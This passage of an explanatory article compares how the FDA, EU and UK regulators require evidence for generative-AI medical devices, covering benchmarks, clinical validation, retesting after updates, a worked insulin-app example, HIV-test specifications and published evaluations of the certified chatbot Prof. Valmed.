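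The FDA would judge how directive an answer is by its substance, so a company could not get a lower rank by adding "talk to your doctor". Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that avoiding words such as "recommend" would not help either. Because a conversation that begins with general information can drift toward instructions, the FDA would consider where realistic conversations end up. It also asks whether the same output is riskier when it goes to a patient, or to a generalist instead of a specialist, because these users may be less able to spot a mistake. The FDA would count sending too many people to hospital as a harm, as well as sending too few.

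Lenz compares the grid with ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for devices, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. In this comparison, autonomy corresponds to probability, because fewer people can catch an error when the software is more autonomous. But neither axis measures how often the software is wrong. Advisory software that errs once in 20 answers would have the same place on the grid as advisory software that errs once in 20,000. This is acceptable for deciding how much testing to require, since nobody knows the error rate before testing, but it means the grid cannot show how safe a product is.

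### Ten things to benchmark

The FDA would assess the finished device, including its instructions to the model, its safeguards and its user interface, so a high HealthBench score for the underlying language model would not be enough. The law firm WSGR reports that the FDA uses the term "benchmarking" for well-defined, published and reusable tests and datasets, but would also allow a sponsor to develop tests for its own device. The ten elements below come from Innolitics' account, and a sponsor would use those that suit its device.

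| Group | Element | What a test might look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognizing danger and escalating | Too much or too little urgency, false reassurance |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Yielding to manipulation, or refusing reasonable requests |
| Safety | Expressing uncertainty and deferring | False confidence where evidence is disputed or outdated |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge and carrying out the task | Current guidelines, drug interactions |
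| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analyzing information | Missing follow-up questions, settling on a diagnosis too early |
| Clinical proficiency | Working with numbers | Doses by weight, unit conversions, implausible values |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Answers that users cannot understand or trust too readily |
| Generalizability | Robustness | Different answers to repeated or reworded questions |
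| Generalizability | Results in subgroups | Worse answers for some dialects or levels of literacy |
| Agents only | Planning and using tools | Unnoticed tool errors, irreversible steps without a human check |

This list covers much of what exam questions leave out, including the inconsistent advice seen in the British study and the failure to ask for missing information.

Sponsors would fix the methods, scoring rules and pass marks in advance. Graders would have to be independent of both the sponsor and the developer of the underlying model. According to Innolitics, the FDA adds that this expectation "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM". Innolitics takes this as conditional permission to use large language models (LLMs) as graders. If the FDA adopted the rule, a company that built its product on an OpenAI model could not rely on another OpenAI model to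 grade it. The Kenyan study did this for one of its analyses. An independent grader could still be inaccurate, as the disagreement among MedHELM's clinicians showed.

### Public benchmarks and a possible common exam

The FDA names three weaknesses of public benchmarks: contamination, saturation (when nearly every model scores close to the maximum) and a lack of representative cases. FDA scientists Garcia, Sidulova and Badano had already warned in *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025) that developers can tune a model to a test at the expense of its performance elsewhere. Benchmarking, as defined, involves published tests, but the best protection against contamination is to keep the cases hidden.

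One option is to publish the test method and have a third party hold the test cases. The FDA asks whether qualified third parties could maintain hidden datasets, run parts of the assessment or provide expert graders. According to WSGR, the agency cites two existing programs as possible models. One accredits laboratories to test devices against recognized standards, and the other qualifies tools that any company can use when developing a device. Neither program currently assesses the competency of generative AI.

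Innolitics concludes that the FDA is considering a common exam whose scores reviewers could compare across applications. That would be a large change from the present system, and the FDA has not committed to it. If every sponsor can write its own test, two insulin advisers could both pass "working with numbers" on different questions, and reviewers could compare them no better than they can compare two 510(k) applications today. The ten headings would make the applications look more alike, but the results would be comparable only if at least some of the cases and the scoring were the same. Somebody would have to pay for those, and CHAI never solved that problem.

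### Five ways to confirm a result in the clinic

Passing the benchmarks would not be enough, because they may not predict how a device performs with real users. The FDA lists five methods of clinical confirmation, which Innolitics describes as increasingly rigorous:

1. Retrospective evaluation, in which the device processes stored inputs from real patients.
2. Shadow deployment, in which it runs silently in a working clinic.
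3. Standardized patient interactions, in which trained actors play patients.
4. Clinician adjudication, in which clinicians judge the device's output on real cases.
5. A prospective clinical study, which may be a randomized trial.

Not every device would need the last of these. The methods are not strictly ordered by rigor, because they detect different failures. Shadow deployment works well for a sepsis model, which reads data that the hospital collects anyway. It suits a chatbot poorly, because each question depends on the patient's earlier answers and the patient never sees the questions. Actors can answer them, but they know what illness they are playing and may describe it more clearly than a worried person would. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce sensibly asks the FDA for examples of when shadow deployment is reliable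 enough to support a review.

The choice of comparison also affects the result. When a question has no single correct answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician in practice. It also asks whether the device should sometimes be compared with the care a patient would get without it, which may be a long wait or no care at all. A product could do worse than a specialist and still improve on a three-month wait for one. The company would then have to show that its users would otherwise have waited, and that the product does not discourage people who have access to a specialist from seeing one.

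### Testing again after an update

A generative device can change when its maker rewrites the model's instructions or when the supplier updates the model. The FDA suggests that the original benchmark results could serve as a baseline. The sponsor would repeat the tests on a schedule and after such changes, and independent clinicians might also review samples of real conversations. The FDA already allows a predetermined change control plan, in which a company describes changes in advance and can then make them without a new application. But Hall Render points out that changes to generative AI are hard to specify beforehand.

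A model developer might not tell the device company everything the company needs to know. The FDA therefore asks about a voluntary master file, in which the developer would confidentially give the agency details such as training data, known failures and commitments to announce updates. Device companies could refer to the file with the developer's permission, but it would not authorize the model for any medical use. Innolitics notes the FDA's concern that developers have "limited incentive to disclose".

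The most important question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics argues strongly that it should, because a premarket study tests one version on one group of patients and can bankrupt a small company. The argument is good for failures that no study of ordinary size would find, but weaker for those a study would have found, since monitoring detects them only after patients have received bad advice. Lenz adds that the FDA has offered a similar trade in guidance on other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

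### An insulin adviser under the scheme

A hypothetical app is designed for people with type 2 diabetes who inject long-acting insulin every evening. They enter their morning blood sugar, and the app recommends how many units to take that night. The FDA gives insulin adjustment as an example of high-consequence advice. The app's tests and all the numbers below are also invented, since the FDA has not said how much evidence any part of the grid would require.

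The exemption for decision support does not apply because the app advises patients directly. The app belongs near the severe end because it gives instructions such as "Take 22 units tonight instead of 20," and too much insulin can cause unconsciousness or death. If it controlled a pump by itself, it would also move to the autonomous end and need the tests for agents. Because it only gives advice, the other nine elements apply.

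In one test case, a man types that his blood sugar is 52 mg/dL and he feels shaky. The app should tell him to take sugar now, before it discusses tonight's dose. In another, a woman types "7", using the other common unit, mmol/L. Her reading equals 126 mg/dL, but an app that interpreted it as 7 mg/dL would treat her blood sugar as life-threateningly low. In a third, a user reports a high reading but has forgotten last night's injection, so the app has to ask about missed doses before it suggests a higher dose. The testers put each case in several wordings and run each wording several times.

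Suppose the app gives no dangerous dose in 300 different cases. The 95% upper limit for its error rate is then about 3 / 300, or 1%. If 10,000 people used the app every day, a 1% rate would mean 100 dangerous doses a day. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 cases without an error. It could generate that many by computer and check the doses against a formula, without a clinician or a language model as grader. But 30,000 variations on 300 stories contain less information than 30,000 different patients, so the true limit would be higher than one in 10,000.

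For clinical confirmation, the company first runs the app on past readings from a diabetes clinic and compares its doses with those the clinicians chose. It then asks ordinary people with diabetes to use the app in scripted situations, to see whether they mention the missed injection. Because the app could cause harm, the company then runs a prospective study in which a nurse checks each dose before the patient takes it. The study can measure blood sugar and how often the nurse intervenes, but with a few hundred patients it will probably include too few severe overdoses to estimate their rate.

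A year later the supplier updates the language model, and the company repeats a benchmark of 1,000 cases with a pass mark of 950. The old version passed 970 cases and the new one passes 960, so the app still passes the benchmark. The new version fails 15 cases that the old one passed and passes 5 that the old one failed. The paired interval for the drop is 1.0 percentage point plus or minus 0.9, so the app has probably become worse.

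The average may also hide where the app has become worse. If 60 of the cases concern dangerously low blood sugar and 10 of the 15 new failures are among them, the app's score on those emergencies could have fallen from 59 to 49 out of 60. A separate pass mark for each element would catch this. Since a language model's answers vary, the company should also run the old version twice to learn how many results change without any update. If the company keeps adjusting the app until it gets the 1,000 cases right, it will need new cases, for the same reasons the FDA discouraged reusing test images.

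### Whether the FDA has already cleared a language model

The company could avoid part of this work by using the language model only for the conversation and a fixed protocol to set the dose. Engineers could then check the arithmetic as they would in any other program, but they would still have to test whether the model interpreted the patient's words correctly and passed the right numbers to the protocol.

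The FDA has already cleared a product with this kind of design, giving UpDoc a 510(k) clearance (K253281) on December 23, 2025. Innolitics describes the product as a narrow function, supervised by a clinician, with a conversational interface around a deterministic protocol. Such a protocol always gives the same output for the same input.

Yet after the discussion paper appeared, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI "in a regulated way". UpDoc's dated and numbered clearance contradicts this, unless the reporter meant that UpDoc was not yet on sale or that its language model does not make the medical decision. The clearance shows that a device that uses a language model can enter the US market through a predicate, without any of the ten benchmarks, but it is not a precedent for an app whose model composes the medical advice itself.

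### Objections from business, doctors and lawyers

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers and developers of foundation models, supports combining benchmarking with clinical confirmation but objects to the idea of general "competency". It wants the FDA to test whether a device can perform particular tasks under its intended use, such as recognizing when a patient needs urgent care, and to record where the device is unreliable.

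This disagreement is partly about wording, because the FDA would also choose the elements according to intended use. But the Chamber is right that the word could mislead. People reasonably assume that a doctor who passes the licensing exam can do many things the exam did not cover. The evidence does not support assuming the same of language models, since extra medical training raised one model's exam score without improving its predictions from hospital records.

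The Chamber also fears that the grid will in effect become a new classification system, with sharp lines that companies design their products around. It asks for objective criteria and worked examples. Covington, too, finds it unclear how the grid relates to Classes I to III. The Chamber also asks the FDA not to presume that software is riskier because patients use it, which is harder to accept. It argues that the risk depends on whether anything checks the output before it affects care. When patients use the software, there is often no such check, and participants in the British study could barely tell good suggestions from bad ones. The Chamber's own example of a riskier tool is one that recommends an immediate change of medication, as the insulin app does.

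In June 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted a policy that AI should assist physicians under their oversight and not make decisions autonomously. That would leave little room for tools at the far end of the FDA's grid. In its response to the discussion paper, the AMA called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that other groups of health care providers want developers to be responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate their own tools. Physician oversight and developer responsibility can conflict, because if a doctor must approve every output, a company will be tempted to blame the doctor for any error that gets through.

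Lenz regards benchmarking and clinical confirmation as verification and validation under new names. The more basic gap Lenz identifies is that the FDA does not discuss how to write requirements for software whose answers vary. A company normally derives its pass marks from the requirements it wrote when it designed the device. In the insulin example, 950 out of 1,000 was an arbitrary number, and running the test carefully would not justify it. The company would have to set the pass mark by working back from the harm that patients and doctors are willing to accept.

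Lawyers also doubt whether the FDA has the power to do all this. It regulates devices, while the states license doctors, and Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some experts question its authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. Lenz thinks the premarket ideas fit existing processes but the monitoring may need new powers. The dispute predates the discussion paper. In January 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported that the device makers' association AdvaMed considered the FDA's existing powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted it to update its pathways. If the monitoring needs a new law, the FDA could not safely relax its premarket demands until Congress passed one.

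### Relaxing human checks in stages

A company could make the trade between early evidence and later monitoring gradually, by relaxing human checks as more patients use the product. To illustrate with stages that are not from the FDA's paper, a nurse in the insulin example might approve every dose for the first 100 patients, review doses after they are given until the 500th patient, and then check a weekly sample.

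The nurse can stop a dangerous dose in the first stage, but in the later stages the patient injects it before anyone checks it. The plan would therefore be better suited to software whose errors do limited harm, such as an app that advises on skin creams, than to the insulin app.

The patient numbers are also small for the decisions that depend on them. If none of the first 100 patients receives a dangerous dose, the true rate of dangerous doses could still be about 3%, and after 500 such patients it could still be about 0.6%. A nurse who reviews the app's dose may also accept one that he or she would not have chosen. To guard against this, the company could have a second nurse choose doses for some of the same patients without seeing the app's answer. An independent body that kept those cases and their answers hidden could also use them to test the next version of the app, or a competitor's.

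## European and British rules on evidence for medical AI

The FDA reviews a company's evidence itself, but in the European Union private organizations called notified bodies do so for most medical software. National authorities accredit these bodies, which audit manufacturers and check each product's technical documents, according to heise online's *Clinical co-pilot receives first approval for Class IIb medical device*. A product that passes carries the CE mark, and its maker can sell it throughout the Union. For HIV tests and some other laboratory products, EU law sets the number of samples to test and the minimum results needed to pass. It has no such rules for clinical AI, so each manufacturer proposes its own tests and a notified body decides whether they are good enough.

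### From risk class to certificate

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation or MDR, sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from low to high risk. Rule 11, as quoted by the Johner Institute, puts decision-support software in class IIa unless a decision based on it could lead to serious harm or surgery (class IIb) or to death or irreversible harm (class III).

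Read literally, this rule puts every sepsis alert in class III, because patients can die of missed sepsis. Official guidance is more lenient because the class also depends on how far the software determines the decision, so a program that helps a doctor decide can be in a lower class than one that makes the diagnosis. The wording of the intended use can therefore change both the class and the evidence that a notified body expects.

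The manufacturer then carries out a clinical evaluation, a planned review of all the data on the product's safety and performance. The MDR sets no minimum number of patients, and the manufacturer specifies and justifies how much evidence the product needs. It can use data from its own studies or from published studies of a device it shows to be equivalent. Normally, only implants and class III devices need a clinical investigation, which is a study of the device in people, and there are exceptions even for these. A class IIb chatbot can therefore reach the market without a trial if the notified body accepts the other evidence.

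The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Clinical Evaluation (MDR) / Performance Evaluation (IVDR) of Medical Device Software* (2020) divides the evidence into three parts, and a benchmark is more useful for some than for others. One part is valid clinical association, which means that the software's output is related to the condition in question. A benchmark adds little to this part for eye-screening software, because ophthalmologists already know which changes in the retina indicate retinopathy.

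Technical performance means that the software reliably produces accurate output from its input. A test on stored photographs measures this directly. The guidance also covers generalizability, which is whether performance on one dataset extends to the wider intended population. Because of its size, the London comparison would be strong evidence on both points for a product meant for English screening.

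Clinical performance is the part of the evidence that a benchmark cannot supply. OpenRegulatory describes it as whether accurate output achieves the product's purpose in its target population and in actual care, and tests on stored photographs cannot show that.

The guidance does not always require proof that software improves patients' health. Under the guidance, the benefit may be accurate information, because the final outcome depends on later tests and treatment. This is reasonable for a program that grades photographs. It is less convincing for a language model that advises clinicians, because good advice does not help patients if clinicians disregard it, as clinical officers in the Kenyan trial often did.

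The manufacturer also has to compare its product with the state of the art, which in the guidance means generally accepted good practice, not necessarily the most advanced technology. A chatbot therefore does not have to beat the leading model on HealthBench, and a manufacturer of eye-screening software might reasonably compare it with human graders.

A manufacturer's duties continue after the sale. Under the MDR, as published on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, it must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 if someone has died. It must also report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents above the rate it predicted. National authorities can demand free access to a device and carry out their own checks on it. The article was written with physical and laboratory checks in mind, but an authority could presumably use the same power to run a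 hidden set of cases through a chatbot already on sale.

### Five hundred positive blood samples

A separate EU law covers laboratory tests and places those with the highest risk in class D. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1107* (2022) sets common specifications for some of these class D tests, including those for HIV, hepatitis B and C, and blood groups. Manufacturers must follow the specifications or show that an alternative is at least as safe and performs at least as well, according to the European Commission's *Common specifications*.

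The manufacturer of a standard HIV antibody test has to try it on at least 400 specimens positive for HIV-1 and 100 positive for HIV-2, the rarer virus. The HIV-1 specimens must include 40 of subtypes other than B, and at least three of every available subtype. The test has to identify every positive specimen. The manufacturer also needs at least 30 series of samples taken at short intervals from newly infected people, to show how early the test detects an infection.

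The manufacturer uses other specimens to measure false alarms. The test must reach a specificity of at least 99.5% in 5,000 or more unselected blood donors. The manufacturer also tests 200 hospital patients and 100 specimens that might cause a false result, such as blood from pregnant women and recently vaccinated people.

A test can meet these requirements and still make errors that matter in practice. If it misses none of 500 positive specimens, its true miss rate could still be about 0.6%, and for HIV-2 alone, with 100 specimens, about 3%. With only three specimens of a rare subtype, a test that misses half of such infections would still detect all three one time in eight. The specificity rule allows 25 false positives among 5,000 donors. If one donor in 10,000 had HIV, a test that just met the rule would produce about 50 false positives for every true one, so a positive result needs confirmation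 by another test.

The regulation also requires a direct comparison with a state-of-the-art CE-marked test, which provides the paired data that separate studies lack. The specifications fix the task, the kinds of specimen and the pass mark, but each manufacturer collects its own specimens, so the specifications fall between a single-study evaluation and a benchmark. Reference laboratories designated by the EU also test class D products themselves.

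### An equivalent for eye-screening software

Eye screening is probably the easiest kind of clinical AI to fit into this scheme. The right-hand column below is an illustration, not an official proposal.

| Requirement for an HIV test | Possible equivalent for eye-screening software |
|---|---|
| 500 positive specimens, with a minimum for each HIV-1 subtype | A minimum number of patients at each stage of disease, for each camera and ethnic group |
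| Samples from the first weeks of infection | Photographs with the faintest signs that still call for referral |
| 5,000 unselected donors, with a specificity of at least 99.5% | Consecutive patients from ordinary screening, with a limit on false alarms |
| 100 specimens likely to mislead the test | Other eye diseases, laser scars and dirty lenses |
| Comparison with a CE-marked test | Both products on the same photographs |

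The pass mark would have to be lower than the one for HIV, because a rule that strict would reject nearly every product on the market. In London, the most sensitive of the eight products flagged 99.5% of visits with proliferative retinopathy. A product with that sensitivity would have only about an 8% chance of flagging all 500 cases in a sample of that size.

A workable rule might require the lower end of the 95% interval for sensitivity to be at least 97%, though whoever set the rule would have to justify that threshold. A product could then miss up to 7 of the 500 cases and still pass. A product with a true sensitivity of 99.5% would pass more than 99% of the time, while one with a true sensitivity of 96.8%, the figure for MONA in London, would pass about 1% of the time.

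The test cases pose a greater difficulty because developers can train a model on the photographs, so an independent body would have to hold them. Chemical tests do not have this problem, since a test does not change when its maker tries it on a blood sample.

Establishing the reference answers is a further obstacle for other kinds of AI. A laboratory can usually settle a disputed HIV result with a different method or a later sample from the same person, but no later sample can show when a patient's sepsis began. A common specification for sepsis alerts would therefore first have to define onset and specify which predictions count.

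### What the AI Act adds for medical devices

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, applies to medical devices alongside the MDR. *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations* notes that, under Article 6(1) and Annex I of the Act, decision-support software is high-risk if it qualifies as a medical device and needs a notified body's assessment. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and the measures the manufacturer used to assess it.

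Article 15(2), the Act's provision on benchmarks, requires the Commission to work with measurement and benchmarking bodies to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. It does not oblige the Commission to produce a test or manufacturers to use one. Without a shared test, the accuracy figures in two products' instructions may not be comparable.

These duties do not apply to medical devices yet. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on July 27, 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). They moved the date for AI in medical devices and other regulated products from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. They also kept a grace period for systems already on sale. Under Article 111(2), the high-risk duties apply to those systems only if their design changes significantly after the new date. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus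 on AI has been published* discusses the scope of this grace period.

The European Parliament says the delay is meant to ensure that the necessary standards and support are in place. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing the standards for the AI Act. A manufacturer that follows a harmonized standard, meaning one the EU recognizes for this purpose, is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The Commission had wanted to link the start of the duties to the availability of such support, but the final text sets fixed dates, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. If the standards are late again, manufacturers will have to justify an "appropriate" accuracy on their own, much as they do now under the MDR.

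The amendments also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which affects AI built into another product, such as a machine, but hardly affects decision-support software that is itself the medical device. Taylor Wessing adds that negotiators rejected a proposal to move medical devices into the part of the Act that leaves regulation mainly to each sector's own law. Manufacturers therefore have to satisfy both the Act and medical device law. Joint guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group and the EU's AI Board, issued in June 2025, explains how they can combine the documents and assessments, but it predates the new deadlines.

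The device law may also change, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising the MDR and the law on laboratory tests. The revision will take effect only if the Parliament and the Council adopt it, so a company planning its evidence has to work from the current classes while preparing for different ones.

### Prof. Valmed before and after its certificate

Prof. Valmed, a chatbot for doctors made by a German company of the same name, searches a database of medical guidelines and literature and writes answers with references. In April 2025 the company announced that the chatbot had received a class IIb certificate, the first for a decision-support product built on a language model. VDE, a German technology association, had helped with the approval, and a testing organization it co-founded had developed the software. VDE's announcement of the certificate, *Medical co-pilot*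 (2025), described rigorous testing but gave no performance figures.

Prof. Valmed's intended use is broad. According to iatroX's *Prof. Valmed after the CE mark*, written by a company with a competing product, the instructions describe recommendations for diagnosing, treating or monitoring human diseases. Users must have medical training and must not rely on the answer alone. Under the terms of use, the product gives no recommendations for individual patients. Yet in T-Systems' *Certified AI supports physicians in diagnosis and treatment*, an announcement by a sales partner, Prof. Valmed's chief executive says that every analysis includes the medical history and patient records. The product may have changed between the two texts, but if it has not, buyers have reason to ask which of these uses the manufacturer tested.

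Kirschner, Epping and colleagues (2026) state in *Evaluating the First CE‐Marked LLM‐Based Chatbot for Evidence‐Based Neurology* that neither the methods nor the results of the chatbot's certification tests were public when they wrote the paper. In June 2025, they ran their own test, in which they asked the chatbot each of 130 questions based on American neurology guidelines four times. Two raters judged the answers.

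Prof. Valmed was correct on 99 questions, inaccurate on 19 and wrong on 9, based on the most common rating across four attempts at each question. It refused to answer the other three, which were all about establishing brain death. Its ratings varied between attempts on 17 questions. The team had already put the same questions to 16 other models or set-ups. Prof. Valmed did significantly better than eight of them, none of which could search for sources in the same way. It did significantly worse than one, a reasoning model that the team had restricted to two neurology websites.

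The questions and model answers were already public, so contamination may have raised the score. The American guidelines may have lowered the score because the product is mainly for Europe, although it often retrieved those guidelines.

In *Diagnostic performance of Prof. Valmed, ChatGPT-5 Thinking, and OpenEvidence in rheumatology*, Kremer, Langballe and colleagues (2026) compared three products on 60 written cases, many involving rare diseases. Prof. Valmed put the correct diagnosis first in 23% of cases, ChatGPT-5 Thinking in 27% and OpenEvidence, a free medical tool, in 35%. No two products differed significantly, but 60 cases are too few to show that they are equally good. The researchers also noticed that Prof. Valmed's references often seemed unrelated to the question. This matters more than a few points of accuracy, because doctors are supposed to be able to check the answer against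 the references.

A third comparison, *Can Large Language Models Match MS Specialist Training?*, used questions from courses on multiple sclerosis. Prof. Valmed scored slightly higher than GPT-4o and a custom-built model, but the difference could be due to chance.

Together, the results suggest that in mid-2025 the certified product was about as accurate as uncertified ones. Kremer and colleagues reply that certification is mainly meant to ensure risk management, traceability and quality control, not to maximize performance. They are right that a doctor has more protection with a product whose maker must report incidents. But the doctor cannot learn from the certificate whether to expect nine wrong answers in 130 or one. None of the three studies tested doctors using the chatbot, so they provide evidence of technical performance but very little of clinical performance.

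Certification may also slow improvements. Prof. Valmed reportedly ran on a GPT-4 model when reasoning models were already available, and Kirschner and colleagues suspect that certification makes it harder to adopt newer models. A shared test that a manufacturer could repeat within days might help, because a notified body could compare the old and new versions on the same cases before deciding how much else to review.

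### Britain's reliance on European certificates

Britain has its own regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), but also accepts European certificates. iatroX reports that companies can sell devices certified under the MDR in Great Britain until June 30, 2030, if they register them with the MHRA. In February 2026 the agency consulted on accepting the CE mark indefinitely. If it does, any common test the EU adopts will also shape the evidence for many products sold in Britain, even though Britain has no vote on EU law.

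The MHRA has focused on how to test AI. In its AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox that began in 2024, companies and the regulator try out ways of producing evidence under supervision. The first group of products included a language model, similar to Prof. Valmed, that answers clinicians' questions from national guidelines, and software that drafts the summary of a radiology report. Participants used these two products to study how to detect statements that a model had made up. Other projects covered how to explain a model's predictions to clinicians and how to monitor products after hospitals had installed them.

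A sandbox can show that a test method does not work before it becomes compulsory. But it cannot rank products, because it involves only a few volunteers whose products differ. Taking part does not amount to approval.

The MHRA is considering changes for generative AI similar to those in the FDA's 2026 discussion paper. Officials from both agencies discussed frameworks better suited to such products at a conference in Boston in October 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. Companies would have a stronger reason to take a shared test if both agencies accepted the results than if only one did.

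### Binding tests or manufacturers' own methods

Fraser (2026), in *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, complains that regulators give too little guidance on how to evaluate medical AI, and wants clinical researchers to help write common technical specifications. The MDR already gives the Commission the same power to adopt common specifications that it used for HIV tests. It would not need a new act of the European Parliament and Council.

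The best argument for binding tests is that in the EU, manufacturers choose and pay the notified bodies that assess their devices. There are dozens of these bodies, and if each judges a different set of tests by its own standards, a manufacturer with a weak product may find a lenient one. A common specification would give them all the same minimum. Small companies would also know what evidence to prepare before they spend money on a study. The rule would still allow some flexibility, because a manufacturer could use another method if it showed that the method was at least as good.

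The argument for letting manufacturers choose their own methods is that they know what their product is for. A chatbot for neurologists and a symptom checker for parents need to be tested on different cases, so a single test would suit neither. Specifications also go out of date. The Commission adopted the HIV rules in July 2022, and they became compulsory two years later. That is quick for a blood test whose earlier requirements dated from 2002, but a developer may replace a language model several times in two years.

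These objections apply much more to open-ended chatbots than to software with one narrow task. A binding minimum seems justified for diabetic eye screening, where the inputs and disease stages are well defined and a shared test has proved feasible. For chatbots, the Commission could copy the form of the HIV rules. It could specify the kinds of cases, the number of repeated attempts, the comparison with a certified product and a test with the intended users, and leave an independent body to write new cases for each round. The HIV rules already require a similar user test, in which ordinary people try out a self-testing kit and its instructions before it goes on sale.
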